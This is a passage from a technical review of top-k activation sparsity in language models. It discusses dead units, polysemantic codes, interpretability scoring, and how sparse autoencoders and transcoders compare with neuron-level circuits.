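y = αf(x) + (1 − α) · topk(x),

where topk(x) keeps f(x) for the winners and sets the other units to zero. A winner therefore outputs f(x) throughout, while a loser outputs αf(x). The factor α falls from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of training, or 4,000 steps. For the scores (2.1, 0.3, 1.9, −0.5, 2.0, 0.1), with k = 2, f = ReLU and α = 0.5, the output is (2.1, 0.15, 0.95, 0, 2.0, 0.05). The third unit passes on half its score and receives half its usual gradient. A swap at the threshold also causes only half the usual jump.

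This protection ends when α reaches zero, a fifth of the way through training. Takahashi and colleagues say that it greatly improves convergence, but they give no results for a model trained without it. The evidence from the SDMLP is stronger, since its accuracy fell sharply without the gradual reduction of k. But many of its units still died when the earlier layers were trained with it, and in a language model the layers are always trained together.

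A gradual start may not need to be long. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of nonzero weights in their weight-sparse transformers over the first half of training, but schedules that made most of the reduction within the first few steps reached a similar final error. This result is for sparse weights, however, and competition between units may behave differently.

### Giving losers a gradient

A straight-through gradient leaves the competition in place but ignores it when calculating the gradient. The loser still outputs zero, but training treats its output y as if it changed with its score x:

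∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂y,

where L is the error. If a small positive output from the unit would reduce the error, training raises the unit's score. This works even for a unit far below the threshold, so it can rescue dead units. Q-Sparse, which trains this way, matched dense models, but that result does not show how much the straight-through gradient contributed.

The straight-through gradient calculates the effect of a small output, but a unit that crosses the threshold jumps to a large output and displaces another unit. The gradient does not fully account for either change, so the swap may increase the error. The losing unit's outgoing weights also still get no gradient.

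Another option is to calculate the gradient from a smooth approximation of the competition. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the hard rule to compute the output and the softmax to compute the gradient. The approximation is necessary because the winner in this model outputs only a 1, so even the winner's true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The competition selects earlier tokens in attention instead of units in an MLP, but the calculation is the same.

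With a softmax, the gradient depends on how close the competing scores are. For two competitors with softmax shares p and 1 − p, the effect of either score on either output has size p(1 − p). If the scores are 2.0 and 1.9, this is about 0.25. If they are 5 and 0, it is less than 0.007. A unit that loses narrowly therefore gets almost as much gradient as if it had won, but one that has fallen far behind gets almost none. This can stop a unit from dying, but it does little to revive one that is already dead. The same applies to the self-ablating transformers, which also use a softmax for the gradient.

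Zhou and colleagues also describe sparsemax, which replaces the hard rule. It subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the outputs add up to 1. For the example scores, the threshold is about 1.67 and the output is (0.43, 0, 0.23, 0, 0.33, 0). The number of winners varies, and a new winner's output starts from zero, so the output changes continuously. But the units at zero still get no gradient, so sparsemax doesn't solve the problem of dead units.

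### Whether revived units are useful

A dead unit wastes memory and computation but does not interfere with the model's output. Reviving it helps only if it then does something useful. Revived units in SAEs generally seem to be useful, because Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction was substantially worse when they did nothing about dead units. They did not test whether the revived units were as clear as the others.

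Units in the weight-sparse transformers can die by losing their connections, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI kept at least four nonzero weights for each unit. They came to doubt this choice because it made the models' predictions worse, had no clear effect on interpretability, and may have kept alive some irrelevant units that would otherwise have died. They suspect that such units could make a random sample look less monosemantic than the working part of the model is. They still describe the many remaining dead units as a waste of training and hope for better ways to reinitialise them.

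A count of dead units can also miss useless units that are occasionally active. In Anthropic's SAEs, many units were active on only about one token in 10 million. Almost none of these were interpretable, while almost all the more active units were. Neel Nanda trained a similar SAE and found no dead units, but more than half of its units were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare units had the same incoming weights, and on one input, 95% of them were active together. These SAEs used a ReLU with a penalty, but top-k SAEs can have a related problem. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that, even with an auxiliary loss, some units in very sparse SAEs were active occasionally but so rarely that they were counted as dead. The paper suggests that training had settled on a poor solution.

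A unit may also be rarely active because its feature is rare. In one of Anthropic's SAEs, the interpretable units clustered around a rate of one token in 100,000. The resampling rule of Korznikov and colleagues resets units that are active at half that rate, so in a comparable model it would probably erase some meaningful units along with the useless ones. This may matter little for children's stories with a small vocabulary, but a model trained on broader text has many more rare names and technical terms to represent.

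## Whether competition gives each unit one feature

A unit that wins regularly may still respond to several unrelated features. Korznikov and colleagues expect a wide layer with few winners to prevent this, and a small calculation shows why it might. Suppose a layer's best output is the vector u when one feature is present and v when another is, where u and v are perpendicular and have length 1. Two separate units can produce both vectors exactly. If a single unit wins on both features, its best output is the average, (u + v)/2, which leaves a squared error of 0.5 each time. Other units can correct the error by adding (u − v)/2 for the first feature and (v − u)/2 for the second, but each feature then takes up two of the k winning places instead of one.

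Sharing units therefore lets a layer use fewer units but takes up more of the places among the winners. A layer with 8,192 units and 8 places should favour a separate unit for each feature, as long as it has enough units for all the features it needs. If it has too few, it can favour sharing instead, even when only one unit wins.

### One winner with ten meanings

Suppose a layer has ten units, and for each input one unit outputs 1 and the others output 0. Each input contains one of 100 equally common features, and each feature leads to a different next token. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

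If each of the ten units wins on ten of the 100 features, the winner narrows the next token down to ten possibilities. The best prediction gives each of them 10%, for a loss of ln 10 = 2.30 nats. If instead nine units each win on a single feature and the tenth wins on the other 91, the model can predict perfectly on 9% of inputs, but on the rest it can only give 91 tokens equal probability. The average loss is then 0.91 × ln 91 = 4.10 nats. Training therefore favours the first arrangement, even though it leaves all ten units ambiguous and the second leaves only one.

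In general, the cost in this example is ln 100 − H, where

H = −Σ q_j ln q_j

and q_j is the share of inputs on which unit j wins. H measures how much the winner's identity reveals about the input, and it is highest when all units win equally often.

With squared error, by contrast, the two arrangements have the same average loss. Suppose the target is a list of 100 numbers, with 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. For a unit with n features, the best output is 1/n for each of their tokens and 0 for the rest, which leaves a squared error of 1 − 1/n. The average over all inputs depends only on the number of units in use, so it is 0.90 in both arrangements.

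Anthropic made the same argument in *Towards monosemanticity*, using a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally likely features that never occur together, each predicting a different token. If the neuron fires only on feature A, three tokens remain possible whenever A is absent, and the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82 nats. If it fires on both A and B, two tokens always remain possible, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

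The researchers had also trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but they report, without giving figures, that single neurons still had several meanings. They conclude that models trained on cross-entropy will "generally prefer" to represent more features ambiguously rather than fewer features clearly, so changes to the architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. This conclusion is consistent with a model in which most units have one meaning.

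They add that squared error may even favour clear units if some features matter more than others. For example, suppose the four features have frequencies of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. A neuron that fires on only one common feature gives a squared error of 0.46, compared with 0.48 for a neuron that fires on one common and one rare feature. Cross-entropy still favours the mixed neuron, at 0.67 nats compared with 0.76.

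The argument applies only when there are fewer units than features. With 100 units, each feature could have its own unit with no loss. The ten units are also the model's only source of information about the input. An MLP in a transformer does not have to represent every feature, because it adds its output to a hidden state that already carries many of them.

The example also makes every grouping equally good, because no two features share a next token. In real text, many features lead to similar predictions, and putting those on the same unit harms the predictions less, or not at all if the features lead to exactly the same probabilities. A unit that serves several features may therefore respond to related things, and an observer might reasonably describe it as having one broad meaning.

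A top-k unit can mix features in a way that an on-or-off unit can't, because it passes on its value. Suppose a unit with value y adds 10y to the model's score for one token and 20y to its score for another, and the second token's score also has a fixed 20 subtracted from it. At y = 1 the scores are 10 and 0, so the first token is more likely. At y = 3 they are 30 and 40, so the second is more likely. One unit can therefore mark one feature when it fires weakly and another when it fires strongly.

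### Two winners and 45 features

With k = 2, the same ten units form 45 pairs, so a network can assign a different pair to each of 45 features. Each unit then belongs to nine pairs, so it is active for nine unrelated features. This is a simple combinatorial code, and the next layer can read it by adding the activations of the two units in a pair. The table shows the sum for the feature that units 1 and 2 represent.

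| Feature present | Number of such features | Unit 1 + unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The feature itself | 1 | 2 |
| A feature that shares one unit with it | 16 | 1 |
| A feature that shares neither unit | 28 | 0 |

A threshold of 1.5 picks out the right feature. A language model does not need the threshold, because the softmax at its output exaggerates differences between scores. If the model multiplies each sum by 10, the correct token gets a score of 20, compared with at most 10 for the others. Its probability is then 99.9%, and the loss is less than 0.001 nats. If each of the ten units instead represented one feature and none fired for the other 35, the loss would be (35/45) × ln 35 = 2.77 nats. In this example, the loss is much lower when each unit has nine meanings, and unlike in the one-winner example, the model keeps almost all the information.

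Olah (2023) explains in *Distributed Representations* why such codes are possible. A set of m on-or-off neurons can represent only m features if the features can occur in any combination, but the number grows exponentially with m if only one feature occurs at a time. In the second case, the network needs a nonlinear step to read the features. The pair code works because it does not represent combinations of features.

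The code also limits what the next layer can compute in one step. For example, no set of weights can make a later unit fire on the features with pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} but not on those with pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Whatever the weights on units 1 to 4, the scores for the first two features add up to the same total as the scores for the other two. The first two scores therefore cannot both be above the threshold while the other two are both below it. With one unit per feature, the later unit could respond to any selection of features.

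### When several features occur at once

The main objection to the pair code is that real text usually has several features at a time. If the features with pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} occur together, all four units would have to win, but k = 2 allows only two winners. If units 1 and 3 win, the next layer receives the pair for a feature that isn't present. With one dedicated unit per feature, both features could be represented.

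Raising k to 4 does not solve the problem. If units 1 to 4 are all active, the features could be {1, 2} and {3, 4}, or {1, 3} and {2, 4}, or {1, 4} and {2, 3}. If the two features share a unit, so that only units 1, 2 and 3 are active, there are also three possible combinations. Every combination of two features is therefore confused with two others, unless the strengths of the units help to tell them apart. As a result, this code does worse on data with many simultaneous features.

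However, most of the confusion disappears in a wide layer. The 8,192 units in each layer of Korznikov and colleagues' main model form more than 33 million pairs. If a network used only 16,384 of these pairs, chosen at random, to represent twice as many features as units, each unit would serve four features on average. Four simultaneous features would fill the eight places, and the eight active units would form 24 pairs besides the four intended ones. Each of these 24 would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of representing another feature, so a false reading would occur on only about 1% of inputs.

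The remaining drawback of using a pair of units for each feature is that it takes up two of the k places for active units. With eight places, the layer could mark eight features at once using one unit per feature, but only four using pairs. Whether training favours units that each represent one feature then depends on whether places or units are scarcer. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* assumes that a typical network has far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features, which would make units scarce. A small k makes places scarce too, which is the best reason to expect top-k to help.

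Features that appear together can also encourage mixing. If two features nearly always appear together, marking both with one unit instead of two leaves room for another active unit. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves that sparse autoencoders also form polysemantic units when two features are often present together, even if they occur together no more often than chance would predict. This happens because the autoencoder must reconstruct the input accurately with a limited number of active units. The result concerns reconstruction rather than next-token prediction, but a top-k layer in a language model has a similar limit.

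### Compressing a sparse layer

Korznikov and colleagues tested what happens to clear units when a network has fewer units. They trained a dense layer, with 1,024 units and no top-k step, to imitate their main model's sparse middle layer, which had 8,192 units and 8 winners. The only training objective was to minimise the squared error between the two layers' outputs. After 50,000 steps, the remaining error was 7.8% of the normalised total.

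To compare the layers, they measured each dense unit's average activity when a given sparse unit was active. About 20 dense units accounted for 80% of this activity for a typical sparse unit, and about 150 sparse units accounted for 80% of a typical dense unit's activity. These numbers are consistent because there are eight sparse units for every dense one, and 8 × 20 = 160.

One dense unit mainly combined four unrelated sparse units, which promoted words for parts of the body, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". The weights showed the same mixing. The average of the sparse units' weight vectors, weighted by each unit's share in a dense unit, had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense unit's own weights. Shuffling the sparse units reduced this to 0.15.

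The figure of 150 suggests a combinatorial code, in which each feature uses a set of about 20 dense units and each dense unit belongs to many sets. If the dense layer had divided the sparse units into groups, each dense unit would have served only eight of them. The measurement may exaggerate the overlap, because eight sparse units are active at every token and a dense unit that responds to one of them also appears to respond to the other seven. Sparse units that were often active together used more similar sets of dense units, which could reflect this effect as well as real sharing.

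The experiment supports the view that a shortage of units causes mixing, but it changed two things at once, because the dense layer had an eighth of the width and no competition. A top-k layer with 1,024 units would show whether competition alone keeps units separate in a narrow layer, but Korznikov and colleagues did not train one for this comparison. Their AutoInterp scores separate the two causes better, since the top-k model scored well above a dense model of the same width.

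### Competition in networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues combined competition with sparse weights. In their sparsest transformers, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each unit has few connections. The competition comes from AbsTopK, which they applied at many points inside the attention and MLP layers, usually keeping a quarter of the values at each.

They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could perform it and counted the connections between them. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same prediction error.

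Some competition improves the balance between small circuits and low prediction error in these models, but too much makes it worse. Gao and colleagues tested this by varying the share of activations kept while holding the number of nonzero weights and total parameters constant, but they don't say exactly where the decline began. Because the measure combines prediction error with the size of whole circuits, the decline doesn't necessarily mean that single units became less clear. The model may instead have had too few active units to represent the features required at each token.

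Gao and colleagues also found that sparse weights let them keep more activations without the units becoming polysemantic. Restricting the connections thus helps limit each unit to one feature, as competition does in the model of Korznikov and colleagues. This may explain how both groups report many clear units, although the first keeps a quarter of the activations and the second a thousandth.

In the circuits for harder tasks, several units often still represented one concept together while also doing other work, though there was much less of this sharing than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition across groups of a few units may help the model, much as in the pair code. They also suggest that making the models much wider, closer in width to SAEs with millions of units, might remove the superposition.

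A unit's strength also matters in these circuits. One unit has different values outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within another list. Its meaning is clear, but recording only whether it was active would miss part of that meaning. Another unit is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and close to zero elsewhere. It keeps this meaning across the whole training text, but the researchers chose it as an especially clear example and say that not all units are like it.

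### Competition between experts

In mixture-of-experts models, the competition is between blocks of units rather than individual units. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) found in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* that units in very small models of this kind were more monosemantic when a smaller share of the experts was active.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same pattern in 12 language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a type of LaTeX expression, they trained a simple classifier to detect it from the activity of 1 to 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, the concept does not need a combination of neurons. The classifiers did better on neurons from experts than on neurons from dense models, and the gap was largest with one neuron. They also did better on a mixture-of-experts model that has 7 billion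 parameters and uses 1 billion for each token than on a dense model with 7 billion parameters from the same family. They did less well on Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, than on a Qwen model that activates about 6%.

The comparison favors experts, because Herbst and colleagues chose the best expert for each concept and tested each expert only on the tokens that the model sent to it. This routing had already removed many inputs on which a neuron might have responded to something else. Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, describe the units of active experts in these models as still polysemantic.

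The two positions may be compatible, because a neuron can detect one concept well and still respond to others. In the pair code, unit 1 fires whenever the feature with pair {1, 2} is present, but also on 8 of the other 44 features. If half of the test inputs contain the feature and the rest are drawn evenly from the others, unit 1 finds every positive input and gives a false alarm on 18% of the negative ones. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, is then 0.92 out of 1, even though the unit responds to nine features.

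### Specialised units without competition

Units can also specialise without top-k. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units and no top-k step. The data came from 25 or 50 clusters, each with its own rule for predicting the answer. The networks received no cluster labels.

The researchers call a unit specialised if its weights point almost entirely towards the directions that matter for one cluster (a score of at least 0.9 out of 1). They then calculate the share of its squared activation that comes from inputs in that cluster. In the table, a specialised unit is monosemantic if this share is more than half. All percentages are of the units that contribute noticeably to the output, and those for monosemantic units come from multiplying the paper's averages.

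| Activation function | Specialised, 25 clusters | Also monosemantic | Specialised, 50 clusters | Also monosemantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 10% | 22% | 22% |
| GELU | 78% | 36% | 75% | 49% |
| ReGLU (gated ReLU) | 44% | 42% | 75% | 75% |
| SwiGLU (gated SiLU) | 58% | 41% | 40% | 27% |

With random weight directions, almost no units would count as specialised. But the gap between the columns shows that a unit can be tuned to one cluster and still fire on others. In the data with 25 clusters, a specialised unit responds to one number that identifies its cluster and another that predicts the answer within it. The second number also varies at random in the other clusters, where a large value can make the unit fire.

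Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified version of the problem with very small starting weights, each unit turns towards one cluster early in training, and its random starting direction determines which one. With 25 clusters, about 200 units are enough to give a 99% chance that each cluster has at least one unit.

These conditions are about as favourable to clear units as possible. Every input belongs to exactly one cluster, there are at least 80 units per cluster, and the networks minimise squared error. Neither of the two objections applies. The results show that competition is unnecessary when units are plentiful and features are mutually exclusive, but they provide little evidence about text, where neither condition is likely to hold.

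Random starting weights can also produce the opposite result, in which one unit represents several features. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) shows that this can happen by accident, even when a network has enough units for every feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that several features may start out closest to the same unit, and pressure towards sparse activity can keep them there. If 1,000 features each started closest to a random one of 8,192 units, about 61 pairs would share a unit. A top-k layer could easily preserve this sharing, because the units that might have taken over one of the two features receive no gradient.

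A network's initial parameters can matter as much as its training objective. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) compared two ways of making units more monosemantic without top-k. One was a penalty on the size of the activations, which left units polysemantic if it was too weak and harmed performance if it was too strong. The other was to start the units with negative biases, so that each was inactive on most inputs. Without any penalty, this produced units about as monosemantic as those of the best penalised network, with a lower error on the task.

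### Whether the scores cover weak activations

The evidence that top-k units are clear comes mostly from AutoInterp scores, and the test by Korznikov and colleagues included few weak activations. Including so few can raise a score considerably. Suppose a unit fires equally often at strengths 1 and 0.1, and its description is right for the strong activations and wrong for the weak ones. If passages are chosen in proportion to activation strength, only about one of the ten active passages would be weak on average. The unit would then score 0.95 if the judge made no other mistakes. With equal numbers of strong and weak passages, it would score 0.75.

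Other researchers sample more evenly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) ranks a feature's activations by strength, divides them into ten equal groups and takes ten examples from each. It found that descriptions based on the strongest examples are more specific but miss more of the weaker activations. *DECODE* (2026) takes five examples from each quarter of the range. Descriptions based only on the highest activations are also easy to manipulate, according to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024).

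The choice of silent passages matters too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each description on up to 50 active passages from all four quarters and 50 random silent ones. It then adds a harder test that uses silent passages on which a similar feature fires. A vague description can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, the description "noises" for the loud-sounds unit would do well against random sentences but badly against sentences about quiet noises.

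A unit with a high score can also fail to fire when it should. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested this by having a language model write new passages similar in content to those that activate a feature, then checking whether the feature fired on them. Eight of the SAE features it studied scored above 0.9 on automated interpretability, yet none of the new passages activated them. Three of the eight may have failed because the relevant words came right at the start of the passage. The paper also found features that responded reliably and looked clear to a reader but had low automated scores.

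No score of this kind directly measures how many meanings a unit has. If a unit responds to loud sounds and to recipes, the description "loud sounds or recipes" could get a perfect score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* limits this by asking for a single sentence, but one sentence can still list several things.

Top-k units are easier to test fully than SoLU units, whose small activations can hide features that normalization later amplifies. A top-k unit that loses the competition passes exactly zero to the next layer, so its nonzero activations account for everything it contributes. Sampling evenly from weak and strong nonzero activations would therefore be a thorough check of the units in top-k language models.

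The top-k units' high scores may also come partly from the zeros rather than from what the units learned. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* applied a top-k rule to the neurons of ordinary models after training, counting only the most active ones at each token. This alone made the neurons easier to interpret, although they still scored well below SAE features. Korznikov and colleagues scored their dense model of equal width without this step, so some of the top-k model's lead of 0.2 could have the same cause. Scoring the dense model on its eight most active units per token would show how much. Even if the two models then scored equally, the dense model's other activations would still affect its predictions, whereas the top-k model sets them to zero.

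## Top-k training compared with sparse dictionaries fitted afterwards

In a top-k layer, the units that a researcher inspects are the ones that compute the output, so a list of the winners and their values is a complete record of the layer's activity. This approach requires training a new model, which usually predicts text somewhat less well than an ordinary one. Sparse dictionaries (SAEs and transcoders) can be fitted to existing models, but they only approximate those models, and two dictionaries that start from different random weights learn mostly different features. A third option is to apply the top-k rule to the neurons of an ordinary trained model, with little or no further training.

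### From image autoencoders to GPT-4

Makhzani and Frey developed the top-k autoencoder to learn features for image classifiers. It reconstructed pictures of digits and toys through one hidden layer, and a classifier then used the hidden values. On MNIST, with k = 100, units responded to very small pieces of a digit. With k = 40, they responded to longer strokes, which were more useful to a simple classifier. To reach k = 15 without dead units, Makhzani and Frey started at k = 100 and lowered it over the first half of training.

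They also proved a condition under which the k highest scores pick out the right units. Suppose an input is a sum of k dictionary vectors of length 1, with strengths from z_1 (the largest) down to z_k (the smallest). Let μ be the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, between any two vectors in the dictionary. The k highest scores belong to exactly those k vectors if

kμ ≤ z_k / (2z_1).

The condition follows from how much the vectors interfere with each other. Each vector in the sum changes the score of any other by at most μz_1, so a vector in the sum scores at least z_k − kμz_1, and a vector outside it scores at most kμz_1.

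With k = 8 and equal strengths, μ can be at most 0.0625. If the strongest vector is ten times as strong as the weakest, the limit falls to 0.00625. Among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions, the sizes in the top-k language model of Korznikov and colleagues, some pairs have a cosine above 0.3. The rule may still work when the condition fails, but at this scale the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also assumes the dictionary is already correct, so it doesn't show that training will find the right vectors.

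Gao and colleagues applied the method to language models. Their largest SAE has 16 million units and was trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. At the same number of active units, top-k SAEs reconstructed activations better than SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, and the gap was wider for larger SAEs. Top-k units were also easier to describe with simple text patterns, which matched more than 1.5 times as many of a unit's activations as they did for ReLU SAEs, with only slightly more false positives.

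The remaining reconstruction error still worsens the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the largest SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A more common measure compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero. By that measure, the same SAE preserves 98.2% of the model's performance, but the percentage is this high only because zeroing a whole layer is so destructive.

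### Testing dictionaries on a model with known units

A low reconstruction error shows that the dictionary's vectors add up to the right total, but not that the model uses those vectors. Nobody knows which vectors an ordinary model uses, so Korznikov and colleagues ran a test on the middle layer of their top-k model, whose output is by construction a sum of eight known vectors, one from each winning unit.

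They trained an SAE to reconstruct this output and a transcoder to predict it from the layer's input. Both had 8,192 units and k = 8, like the layer itself, so either could have learned the layer's true output vectors. The cosine similarity between each true vector and the closest learned output vector averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The table shows averages over three runs for this setting and four others. The error is the squared error as a share of the normalised total. Matryoshka training fits nested dictionaries of several sizes at once.

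| Setting | Transcoder error | Transcoder cosine | SAE error | SAE cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 8 | 0.009 | 0.709 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| Top-k, k = 4 | 0.024 | 0.661 | 0.068 | 0.378 |
| Top-k, k = 16 | 0.007 | 0.720 | 0.025 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, k = 8 | 0.010 | 0.701 | 0.045 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, k = 8 | 0.036 | 0.559 | 0.053 | 0.365 |

The best match among 8,192 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.24, so both methods found some of the structure. But a cosine of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees, a large error for a method that could have represented the layer exactly.

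Reconstruction error was a poor measure of how well a method found the true vectors. The Matryoshka transcoder and the top-k SAE with k = 8 had the same error, but the transcoder's cosine was 0.559 and the SAE's was 0.464. Raising the SAE's k from 8 to 16 reduced its error by almost a third but hardly changed its cosine.

### How the wrong vectors can give the right sum

For example, suppose a layer has two units with the output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that its output is (a, b), where a and b are the units' non-negative values. An SAE with k = 2 could instead learn the vectors (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and score each by half its dot product with the output. For the output (3, 1), the scores are 2, 1 and −1. The two highest-scoring vectors reconstruct the output exactly, since 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1).

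The same three vectors reconstruct every possible output of this layer, although each is at least 45 degrees away from both true vectors. The SAE receives only the sum, and different vectors can produce the same sum. With thousands of vectors in 256 dimensions, there are many more ways to reach nearly the same sum.

A transcoder could not use these vectors, because it has to calculate its scores from the layer's input. Suppose the two original units apply ReLU to the input numbers x_1 and x_2. To be correct when both inputs are positive, the transcoder would have to score its three vectors by (x_1 + x_2)/2, (x_1 − x_2)/2 and (x_2 − x_1)/2. For the input (−2, 3), these scores are 0.5, −2.5 and 2.5, which give an output of (−2, 3). The correct output is (0, 3), because the first original unit is off. The transcoder's units need to switch off where the original ones do, which pushes training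 towards the original units.

Korznikov and colleagues similarly suggest that the SAE can learn geometrically convenient vectors, while the transcoder has to reproduce the layer's behaviour across its inputs. To the objection that the transcoder had the same form as the layer it was imitating, they answer that it kept its advantage with other values of k and other selection rules, when the two forms no longer matched exactly. But all these variants still calculate linear scores and keep the highest. Most current language models use gated units instead, so a transcoder's advantage may be smaller there.

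Transcoders also make it easier to trace connections between layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed that the direct contribution of one transcoder feature to a later one is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its output vector · the later feature's input vector).

The first factor depends on the text, but the second comes from the weights alone, so it describes the connection for all inputs. When an MLP sits between two SAE features, the strength of the connection itself changes with the text. In a blind test on 50 random features of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, so the two were about equally easy to interpret. An MLP with ReLU and top-k already has the form of a transcoder, so researchers can read input-independent connections from its own weights.

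### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues questioned whether circuit analysis needs a dictionary. They tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons by their influence on this preference, left the highest-ranked ones unchanged and set all the others to their average values.

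Two changes made neurons competitive with SAE features. The first was to use the MLP's hidden neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, on which no activation function acts individually. The switch made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second change was to estimate each neuron's influence with RelP. This method holds the nonlinear parts of the network at their values for the current text, so one backward pass through the resulting linear model gives every neuron's contribution. The standard method, integrated gradients, took ten passes and was less accurate. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost completely, and removing them almost eliminated it.

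They then examined how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Using RelP, they found 257 influential neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the "state" group was the only intervention that left the top answer the same. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron from the "say a capital" group usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

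The same neurons may have unrelated functions in other texts, which these tests would not reveal. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Top-k neurons against transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski made the most direct comparison. They treated each neuron of a gated MLP as two features, one for positive values and one for negative values, because these features respond to different inputs. They kept only the k strongest features at each token, with k between 32 and 128. This turns the existing MLP into a narrow transcoder whose weights are already known.

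The pruned MLP performed badly at first. In Gemma 3 4B, its squared error was larger than that of always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one matrix W per layer to correct the pruned output y:

ŷ = Wy + b.

Reconstruction error measures how far ŷ is from the MLP's real output, and KL divergence measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when ŷ replaces that output. With the correction, neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher reconstruction error. Adding terms to the correction reduced reconstruction error but not KL divergence. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to make little difference to the model's predictions.

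The comparison probably favours neurons, however, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to lower the KL divergence, while the transcoders were trained only to reconstruct outputs. A fairer test would give the transcoders the same extra training. Still, the correction is small, with about 6.6 million weights per layer in Gemma 3 4B, compared with 1.3 billion for a transcoder with 262,144 features.

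Transcoder features were clearly better than neurons at representing specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each pair. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the pairs with transcoder features and 0.0% with neurons.

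The neurons did contain the information, but it was spread across several of them. In the first layer, a classifier using one neuron scored 0.89 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With eight neurons it scored 0.99, about the same as with transcoder features, which is consistent with a combinatorial code.

Some other transcoders matched far fewer than 75.6% of the pairs. In Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder matched 21.7%, a plain top-k transcoder 2.6%, and neurons 0.6%. In the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in the selected experts matched 20.1% without any dictionary. On 113 broader classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or code, single neurons did at least as well as single transcoder features in every model tested.

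The neurons were also harder to tell apart than transcoder features because of their weaker activations. To measure this, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten excerpts that activated one feature and ten that activated another, then asked which of the two an additional excerpt belonged to. The neurons' scores fell further with a larger k, which lets weaker activations through.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

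Many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its input and output vectors both have high cosine similarity with those of the same neuron. The table shows how common these features are in several models. The first two columns are for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model and use a cosine threshold of 0.6. The last column is an average over the second half of the layers and uses a threshold of 0.7.

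| Model | Share of the dictionary | Share of activations | Share of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% | 25% |

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as the others. In most of these models they make up over half of the activations at the chosen layer. The stricter average is lower and varies widely, so the share depends on the model, the layer and the cut-off.

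An earlier experiment on a small model trained on children's stories had found the same pattern. It distilled an MLP into one four times as wide, with a penalty that kept most units inactive, so the new MLP was effectively a transcoder. About 29% of its units copied the output vector of an original neuron, roughly one copy per neuron. These copies contributed most of the new MLP's output and were no easier to interpret than the original neurons. The other units were easier to interpret, but an SAE's were easier still, and the SAE's reconstruction error was less than a third of the new MLP's. This is the opposite of the ranking in the top-k model. In this case, the new MLP differed in form from the original, since it used ReLU instead of GELU.

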